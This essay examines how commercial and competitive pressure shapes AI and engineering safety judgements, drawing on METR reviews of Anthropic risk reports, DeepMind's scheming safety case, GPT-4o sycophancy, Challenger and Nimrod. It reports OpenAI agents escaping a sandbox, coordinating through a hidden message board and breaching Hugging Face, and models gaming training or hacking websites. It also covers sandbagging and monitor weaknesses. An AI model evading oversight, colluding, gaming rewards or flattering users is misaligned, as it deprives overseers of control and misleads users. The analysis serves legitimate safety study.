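METR concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating. It objected to the survey's small sample, its framing, the lack of any option below "unlikely", and Anthropic's decision to count a missing answer as a "no". METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Without additional evidence from after the model's release, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating.

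Anthropic seems to have been right about the risk, but METR's reasons for agreeing did not exist when the company released the model. Staff who used Opus 4.6 every day may have known its limits better than the survey could show. But readers could not check that knowledge, and a survey this coarse might well have given the same result if the rating had been wrong.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response to its comments, so it also reviewed the planned changes. In that second review, METR still judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

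Apart from its objections to the survey, METR argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could take over the work completely. Six months later, this had become the main dispute.

### Just under the line in August

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. By then its policy included a capability threshold based on the speed of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that Anthropic crosses this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation by AI is a plausible cause.

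Anthropic treats this doubling as a possible early warning. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company most fears a cycle in which AI improves AI so quickly that one year brings the equivalent of at least a thousandfold increase in scale. It plans to finish several demanding safety measures, including ambitious security research and central logs of all critical AI development, by the time its models reach the threshold. It therefore has a reason to prefer an answer below two. But a company that plans to sell shares to the public may also gain from a higher answer, since faster research appeals to investors.

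In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this to investors. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), by the commentator Markus Brinsa, reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

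The public sentence was probably true as far as Anthropic knew. If its uncertainty followed a bell curve centred on 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the real figure exceeded 2 would be 46%, or somewhat less if the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. A company can honestly call that "not yet", but an early warning has to come before anyone is sure. If ignoring a real crossing is four times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act whenever the chance of a crossing exceeds 20%. Readers of the public text could not tell that the chance might be close to even, which makes this a mild case of selective disclosure.

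Other evidence in the report was also ambiguous. Anthropic tested whether models could find the root cause of problems that its staff had already solved, excluding those an earlier model handled reliably. Model 2, an unreleased model, succeeded on 62.8% of them, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. Mowshowitz agreed that the models could not yet do so, but called 62.8% remarkably high. The 85% threshold is Anthropic's own judgement, and the same result would have been a warning if the threshold had been set below 62.8%.

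In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the early warning threshold.

### METR's own estimate and the redactions

METR staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, estimating the speed-up themselves. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

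Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figures behind this varied widely:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
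| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 |

The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case 1.4 would be too low for Anthropic. Readers could quote METR's figure of 1.1 if they wanted reassurance or its figure of 2.9 if they wanted alarm.

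METR estimated that AI probably accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but called the figure subjective. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, found that the polls fitted a doubling of overall progress surprisingly well. Progress depends on both computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speedup requires four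 to nine times as much labour. Because good ideas get harder to find, Cotra estimates that it would currently take about ten times as much, with wide uncertainty. The match with twelve is suggestive, but emoji votes are weak evidence for a calculation that relies on so many assumptions.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

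Anthropic has both safety and commercial reasons for the redactions, since helping competitors go faster could endanger the public and make Anthropic lose its lead. The redactions did not hide the bad news, because METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, many of which McCandlish said matched his own. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot tell whether METR chose well among them.

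METR's estimate of a doubling applies to October, so it does not prove that Anthropic was wrong about July. If progress was still accelerating, the rate could have passed two between July and October. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. METR's "roughly two" has therefore held up slightly better than Anthropic's "not yet".

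### A rating that Anthropic raised

Anthropic also made an inconvenient judgement in the August report. It raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", although it said that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz's summary helps to explain how it could hold both views. Anthropic divided the risk into three parts: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It broke each part down as

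risk = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Anthropic then argued that the total was very small. One of its main claims was that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, such as planning something without revealing it in their written reasoning. It acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

Even a small chance that the argument for such a claim is unsound can account for most of the overall risk. Suppose the argument is 95% likely to be sound and puts the risk at 0.1%, but the risk would be 5% if the argument were unsound. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 0.35%, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound. Anthropic could therefore find its own argument convincing and still be right to choose the higher rating.

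Anthropic had recent reasons to doubt that it would quickly notice a misbehaving model. In one evaluation, its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. The company noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic did not go far enough. He points out that the company separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so the total could hardly be "very low". He was inclined to call it "medium". This is hard to settle because, as he says, the ratings have no strict definitions. A one-step change on such a scale may also have little consequence for the company. But Mowshowitz has a strong prior view, because he expects AI that builds its own successors to end in disaster by default.

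METR also reviewed this section of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their review as relatively lightweight because they had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and its comments did not change any of the reviewers' conclusions. A review like this can find gaps in an argument but not any evidence the company left out of its internal report.

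A METR staff member also tested the monitoring that Anthropic uses to catch misbehaving models internally and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic reported that none was as severe as the ones it already knew about. Mowshowitz at first took this as good news, until Claude Opus, which he was using to edit his article, pointed out that it was less reassuring because it meant Anthropic already knew of worse weaknesses.

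In the same report, Anthropic changed one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low". In February it had listed real-time filters among its protections against chemical and biological weapons, but those filters did not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August. Its February rating was too optimistic, but if nobody at the company had noticed the gap by February, honest error would explain the rating without any bias.

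### DeepMind's argument that its model could not scheme

Google DeepMind made a more formal argument about covert abilities in a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two steps:

1. A model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm in this way.
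2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

DeepMind based the first step on published research and its own threat analysis, and the second on tests that used stand-in tasks. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined both steps in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months and had little contact with DeepMind.

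They challenged the first step by looking for severe harms that had required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty code sent millions of orders to the market within 45 minutes. Both were accidents, so they show that one bad change can cause great damage if it gets past ordinary checks, but not that a scheming model could do the same. The Knight Capital example is weaker because Barrett and colleagues had themselves defined severe financial harm as losses above $1 billion.

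DeepMind had also claimed that human employees under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. It supported this with a short paragraph asserting that such oversight had stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company. Barrett and colleagues considered this argument an intuitive analogy rather than evidence.

On the second step, the reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. They declined to put numbers on these judgments because they thought any numbers would be highly subjective.

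DeepMind's argument holds if the model lacks either of the two abilities, which seems to make the argument safer. If each ability has a 10% chance of being present and the two are independent, the chance that the model has both is 1%. But if the model did badly on both sets of tests for the same reason, such as deliberate underperformance, the chance could be as high as 10%. Barrett and colleagues objected that DeepMind had not ruled out a shared cause of this kind.

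Barrett and colleagues also found the claim too vague to assess fully. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, and "internal deployment" could mean use by a few research teams or across a company with about 185,000 employees. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it as exploratory research. They concluded that it had important gaps as support for a high-stakes deployment, which would matter less if it was only research. They did not argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme, so their review weakened DeepMind's support for its conclusion but did not show that the conclusion was false.

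Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter its developers' confirmation bias. Spamann's law students came to favour the side they argued for within an hour, so reviewers who argue that a system is unsafe may exaggerate the flaws they find. But Barrett and colleagues also called DeepMind's argument unusually explicit, noted that DeepMind had itself published some of the argument's weaknesses, and said that the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

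### Social benefit in a risk report

Anthropic's February and August reports each contain a section on the benefits of the company operating as a frontier AI developer. In February, Anthropic listed three kinds of benefit: putting AI to especially beneficial uses, making safer practices feasible, and informing the world about AI. It reasoned that because its risks were low, its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" by keeping the company in a position to provide such benefits.

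This is close to the role Douglas would allow. Anthropic stated its risk estimates and then openly weighed the benefits against them, so a critic can dispute each separately. But these benefits come from the company's position rather than from any particular model, so they would count in favour of almost any release that kept Anthropic competitive. They are also hard to measure. If the company believed its presence at the frontier lowered the risk from other developers by one percentage point, it could justify adding almost a point of risk of its own, and outsiders would struggle to test either figure.

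Anthropic assesses both marginal risk, which is what its own systems add to the danger from other developers' systems, and absolute risk, which is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. Marginal risk can be small even when absolute risk is large. If five developers offer equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little, and all five models stay on the market. Anthropic partly guards against this argument by reporting both kinds of risk.

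Even when a report discusses risks and benefits in separate sections, people's views of the benefits may affect their judgement of the risks. In experiments by Finucane and colleagues, participants who read about a technology's benefits tended to lower their estimates of its risk. Anthropic's staff know the case for the company's existence before they assess a model, and some probably joined because they believed it. METR's reviews of the August report cover its sections on automated research and misalignment, so they do not test the claims about benefits.

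### Bias, haste or chance

Three of the faults in Anthropic's reports made the risk look smaller: the missing answer it counted as a "no", the private doubt about the speed-up it left out, and the February rating for chemical and biological weapons. If errors were equally likely to make the risk look smaller or larger, all three would make it look smaller one time in eight, so chance can't be ruled out.

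Reviewers also tend to look harder for false reassurance than for false alarms, which can make an unbiased developer look biased. If such a developer made ten errors in each direction, and reviewers caught six of the reassuring errors and one of the alarming ones, six of the seven errors they reported would favour the developer.

Haste could easily explain the survey error, since anyone can overlook a blank answer. It explains the August wording less well, because Anthropic's private version already included the missing qualification. Someone may have removed the qualification to protect commercially useful information, but the sentence that Brinsa quotes contains no technical detail.

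People without a stake in a low figure also underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's private estimate in August was closer to METR's eventual answer than Greenblatt's forecast was. Better information can make an interested party more accurate even if it is biased, as may have happened with the rating agencies that bond issuers paid.

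The stronger evidence of optimism in August is therefore the difference between Anthropic's public and private wording. Motivated reasoning should have affected the private estimate too, but that estimate was close to two, and Anthropic admitted that the real figure might be higher. This suggests favourable presentation more than sincere optimism.

These cases are also a poor sample of the industry. METR has reviewed at least five of Anthropic's risk reports or sections of them, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Not all the reviews were so critical. METR (2026) found in March that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly in its sabotage report for Opus 4.6. Companies that publish their arguments and invite reviewers probably have less to hide, so other developers may read their own evidence more optimistically than Anthropic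 does. But publishing a 186-page report also gives critics more to find, and can make a company look worse than a competitor that publishes almost nothing.

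## Case reports of releases under commercial and schedule pressure

Readers of a risk report can rarely find out whether its estimate was right, but customers sometimes discover a fault within days of a product's release. Investigators can then ask what the company knew beforehand. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is unusually well documented because the company published its own account of the decision and journalists later interviewed many of its staff.

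### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and users quickly complained that the model was sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing too readily. The updated model also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which could harm people who relied on it for personal advice. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

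According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had several kinds of evidence before the launch:

- Offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users.
- In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions with those to the old one, users seemed to like the update.
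- Some of the expert testers who talked to the model at length thought it "felt" slightly off, and were more worried about its tone and style.

OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions, but launched it because users had responded well. It later described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

User approval was the ambiguous signal, because people may give a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up for being better or for being flattering. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind its A/B tests used. A good test result was therefore partly a sign that the training had raised ratings as intended, whether or not that was a good goal.

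OpenAI discounted its testers' unease, which was subjective and vague. In an invented example, suppose 10% of updates are seriously sycophantic, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of those but only 10% of the others. Their unease then raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10% to 40%. If 90% of sycophantic updates win their A/B tests, compared with 50% of the others, a win raises that chance further, to 55%. Whenever flattery helps a model win, a win is a reason to suspect flattery more, but OpenAI treated it as a reason to set the testers' doubts aside.

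Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) put more emphasis on commercial pressure in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. Four employees said that users in the trial were more likely to return daily to the version that OpenAI chose. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had objected to that version, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had written that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never led to a formal objection, but the employees describe a much clearer warning than OpenAI does.

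### Whether a missing test explains the mistake

Nathan Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, gives a simpler explanation in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025). He thinks that OpenAI failed to measure the relevant signal and that researchers naturally trust measurements over gut feelings. With perhaps hundreds of favourable numbers, they could easily overlook what had not been measured. He rejects the suspicion that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose. People who train models' behaviour at several companies told him that they gave no thought to keeping users engaged.

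OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, which fully explains why the offline evaluations found nothing. The missing test only partly explains the decision to launch, because the testers had noticed something the evaluations missed. The staff who trained the model may have had different priorities from the managers who chose among the finished versions, so Lambert's sources and the Times's could both be right.

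OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test may have had a commercial cause. Its published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, its researchers were working on related tests, and Anthropic had built one in 2022. But a company could build many tests, and the lack of this one does not show that anybody avoided it. Better evidence would come from a launch where testers liked the new version and users disliked it. Releasing that version would suggest that OpenAI had simply misjudged one measurement, while always siding with users would make profit a more likely explanation.

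After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and poor personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give its testers' impressions more weight and explain the known limitations of smaller updates.

The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had this fault, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI knew about the problem by then, so this looks more like accepting a flaw than misreading the evidence. The company was still under commercial pressure in October 2025, when the head of ChatGPT told staff that competition was the fiercest it had faced, and an accompanying memo set a goal of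 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Challenger and the burden of proof

Managers also overrode expert doubts before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber rings meant to seal the joint failed in the cold. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, demonstrated the fault by clamping some of the rubber and dipping it in iced water. Motherboard quotes his conclusion that for at least a few seconds there was "no resilience in this particular material" at 32°F (0°C).

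Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had raised this danger the evening before. They advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. Their evidence looked mixed, because gas had leaked past the seals on that flight but also on one at 75°F. The discussion concentrated on flights with damaged seals and left out the undamaged ones. The commission later included them all:

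| Temperature of the seals | Flights | Flights with heat damage to the seals |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature made no difference, there was about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones. The commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it was. But the full record was still much less ambiguous than the part people discussed that evening, and the air at launch was only 36°F.

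NASA officials challenged the engineers' advice. Thiokol's managers then met privately, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. The commission concluded that they had done so to accommodate a major customer. It also described relentless pressure on NASA to fly more often. The agency had managed nine flights in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but at that evening's meeting they had to prove beyond doubt that it was not. Reversing the burden of proof in this way can decide the outcome when evidence is ambiguous. If the evidence puts the chance of disaster at 20%, nobody can prove that the launch is safe or that it is unsafe. The usual rule would then stop the launch and the reversed one would allow it, even if everyone agreed on the 20%.

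Feynman found in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at management's rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle's record only slightly favoured the managers' estimate of the risk over the engineers'. NASA had completed 24 missions without losing a shuttle, which had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and an almost 100% chance if the managers were. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

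The managers' figure was clearly too low, but it is less clear that pressure caused the error. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's staff had come to regard seal damage as normal over several years, because each flight with damaged seals returned safely, and that they had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. If she is right, they sincerely misread the evidence, and the demand for more flights could have encouraged this without anyone feeling that they had compromised on safety.

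### Pilots' reactions and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor indicated that the plane's nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault and correct it within about four seconds.

The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this assumption in 2019. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by making the software move the aircraft's tail, but had not simulated the sensor fault that could cause that movement. A real sensor fault also sets off several alarms, so Boeing's test pilots faced an easier problem than the crews of the two aircraft. An AI safety test may likewise present a model with a simplified version of a danger.

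A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulation and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing kept its assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. A single slow reaction is ambiguous, since it could mean that the assumption was wrong or that the pilot had a bad day.

The committee's investigators described intense financial pressure on Boeing to compete with Airbus's more fuel-efficient A320neo. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their existing 737 pilots to the new model without simulator training, and had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. A finding that pilots struggled with MCAS would have threatened this selling point. Boeing's profit therefore depended on the judgement that pilots could handle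 MCAS, which turned out to be wrong. Commercial pressure is usually less closely tied to a particular safety judgement.

But Boeing's assumption predated the MAX. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would react quickly and correctly, and gave no clear directions about multiple alarms. An engineer with no stake in sales might have used the same figure. The commercial incentive may have mattered more after the 2012 simulation, when Boeing had to decide whether one bad result justified revisiting the assumption.

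In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA relied partly on new instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash followed three months later. The FAA could have made this mistake without underestimating the danger, either by overestimating how well pilots would follow the instructions or by accepting too much risk in the meantime.

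### Earlier warnings at OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment during a hacking evaluation and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents that were supposed to work separately had used an internal software store as a message board to share ways around their restrictions.

Staff had seen parts of this before. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool then raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on call traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, but decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

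The software store failed on 4 July because of heavy use by the agents. OpenAI's security team closed one of the agents' routes to greater access and rebuilt the store, which also erased the message board. Evaluations then resumed. The leaders of the response did not know that the message board existed or understand the importance of the agents' communication. Agents created a new message board by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face three days later.

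OpenAI says the wider implications of the early signs were "not yet understood". Staff seem to have treated the signs as ordinary security faults to repair one by one, rather than as evidence about the models' behaviour. Poor communication between teams could explain this optimistic reading just as well as a wish to keep the evaluations running. Neither account mentions cost or schedule as a reason for continuing.

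Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the attack at OpenAI's offices for METR and Redwood Research, but they did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the company's response. The account of how staff interpreted the warnings therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

### Judging warnings after the outcome

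A warning looks clearer to people who know what happened next. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving people accounts of obscure historical events and telling some of them how the events ended. Those people rated the ending they had read as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Someone reading about the message board today has information that the on-call staff in June lacked, because they did not yet know which of the many odd events at OpenAI that spring would matter.

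In its own review, OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring system would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. But the company had improved its monitors with knowledge of the incident, so they may do worse against a kind of misbehaviour nobody has seen yet.

Investigators also choose their cases by outcome. Suppose experts have doubts about 30 of 100 releases, three of those 30 go badly wrong, and the other 97 releases go well. Anyone who investigates the three failures will find an ignored warning in each. Yet a rule of stopping whenever experts have doubts would also delay 27 sound releases. That might still be worthwhile if a failure does more than nine times as much harm as a delay, but no one can learn from the three case reports how many sound releases the rule would delay. OpenAI has not reported how often its testers felt uneasy about earlier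 GPT-4o updates that turned out well.

Case reports are better at showing how a misreading happens than how often it happens. Records of the Challenger launch decision show managers changing their recommendation within an evening while the engineering evidence stayed the same, which an average across many launches could not show. To estimate how often commercial pressure biases such decisions, researchers would also need records of the warnings that companies ignored without harm and the releases they cancelled, which companies rarely publish.

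### Developers that slowed down

OpenAI and Anthropic each said in August 2026 that they had slowed some of their work. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public and competing closely with each other, so profit and early release should have pushed them to carry on. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the companies described what they had done:

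| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Two-week pause for its latest models intended for release | Pause of several weeks in higher-risk training environments for unreleased models |
| Evaluations | Stopped runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then restarted them case by case | Paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own |
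| Still on hold when announced | Its largest planned training run of this kind, and many other tasks | Some high-risk training environments |

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Neither company said how much money its pauses cost, so it is hard to judge how much they sacrificed.

OpenAI also slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached a critical level of hacking ability. It required evidence of safety before release, whereas NASA had required evidence of danger to delay the Challenger launch. Anthropic had been more lenient when it could not cleanly rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed its research threshold. However, Astra's delay was short, and OpenAI published its system card sixteen days after announcing the slowdown.

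These decisions show that commercial pressure does not always win, but they are weaker evidence of how companies treat ambiguous results. By August OpenAI's models had broken into another company, and Mowshowitz thinks the misalignment had become too obvious for OpenAI to pretend not to notice. OpenAI also had an incentive to pause. Several senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Axios, 2026).

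On 14 August, Anthropic said that it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) contrasts this with the pauses that Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, some of which were probably under way by 14 August. The two statements do not strictly conflict, because a pause in certain training environments is not a pause in all work on a model, but readers of the 14 August statement would not have expected the pauses.

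Anthropic's decisions from earlier in the year are better evidence of caution, because they came before any public incident. In February it noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats, apparently to earn a reward for honesty. Anthropic treated both habits as signs that the model was learning to game its training, though a developer in a hurry could have dismissed them as harmless. It discarded three days of work and changed the training environments.

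In April, Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month while it checked them, and found problems in more than 10%. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and similar work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Some of this made commercial sense, since a theft of its models would have been expensive. Anthropic described these decisions only after its models had caused incidents, when it had reason to point to its earlier care.

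Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment severe enough for its models to hack real websites. It suspects that motivated reasoning by the models contributed to the hacking. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and may have explained away signs that they had reached the real internet.

Some of Anthropic's human reviewers had made a similar mistake. By spring the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. Anthropic is now making it harder to dismiss a warning. It gave no figures on how often reviewers mistakenly removed sound environments, so outsiders can't tell whether the rush made reviewers optimistic or just less accurate.

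## Case reports of military advantage and national rivalry

Rivalry could affect safety judgements in two ways. People may agree on how dangerous a system is but raise the limit in the deployment rule because falling behind a rival seems worse. This can be a defensible choice, and officials often state it openly. Rivalry may also lead people to read the evidence optimistically and believe the system is safer than the evidence suggests, which is much harder to document.

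### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident, according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

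The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had spent nearly four years and over £400,000 producing the safety case. In a safety case, engineers list the hazards, rate how severe and how likely each one is, and close each hazard once they have shown that it is under control. In his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that BAE Systems and the ministry team had not properly closed or mitigated 40% of the risks, including the fatal one. The ministry accepted the work with little challenge, and officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

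An open hazard is ambiguous because nobody has yet established whether it is harmless or deadly. The people involved with the Nimrod aircraft widely assumed that it was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, according to the inquiry quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. A long record is evidence of safety, but a fault that destroys an aircraft once in 10,000 flights on average has a 37% chance of causing no loss in 10,000 flights. The Nimrod had also aged over those years, and engineers had modified it for refuelling in the air, which added to the fire risk. METR agreed with Anthropic's low risk rating based partly on a much shorter record.

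Haddon-Cave thought military safety cases in general tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted. He recommended calling them "risk cases" to remind their authors to manage risks rather than assume safety.

The Nimrod's assessors underestimated the risk, but it is unclear how much military need contributed. The air force was using the aircraft heavily in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and the ministry kept postponing its retirement. Haddon-Cave lists both among the causes, along with budget cuts and reorganisation. But 30 years of successful flying could make a civilian airline complacent too, and BAE Systems had a commercial reason to finish the job. The case did not involve a race with a rival state.

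### Blast and fire in nuclear war plans

An organisation can also misjudge a danger because it is used to measuring something else. In *Whole World on Fire*, Lynn Eden examined how American planners predicted the damage from nuclear weapons. For more than half a century they counted blast damage but left out fire damage, although fire had devastated Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She argued that the weapons could be two to five times as lethal as the planners' models predicted.

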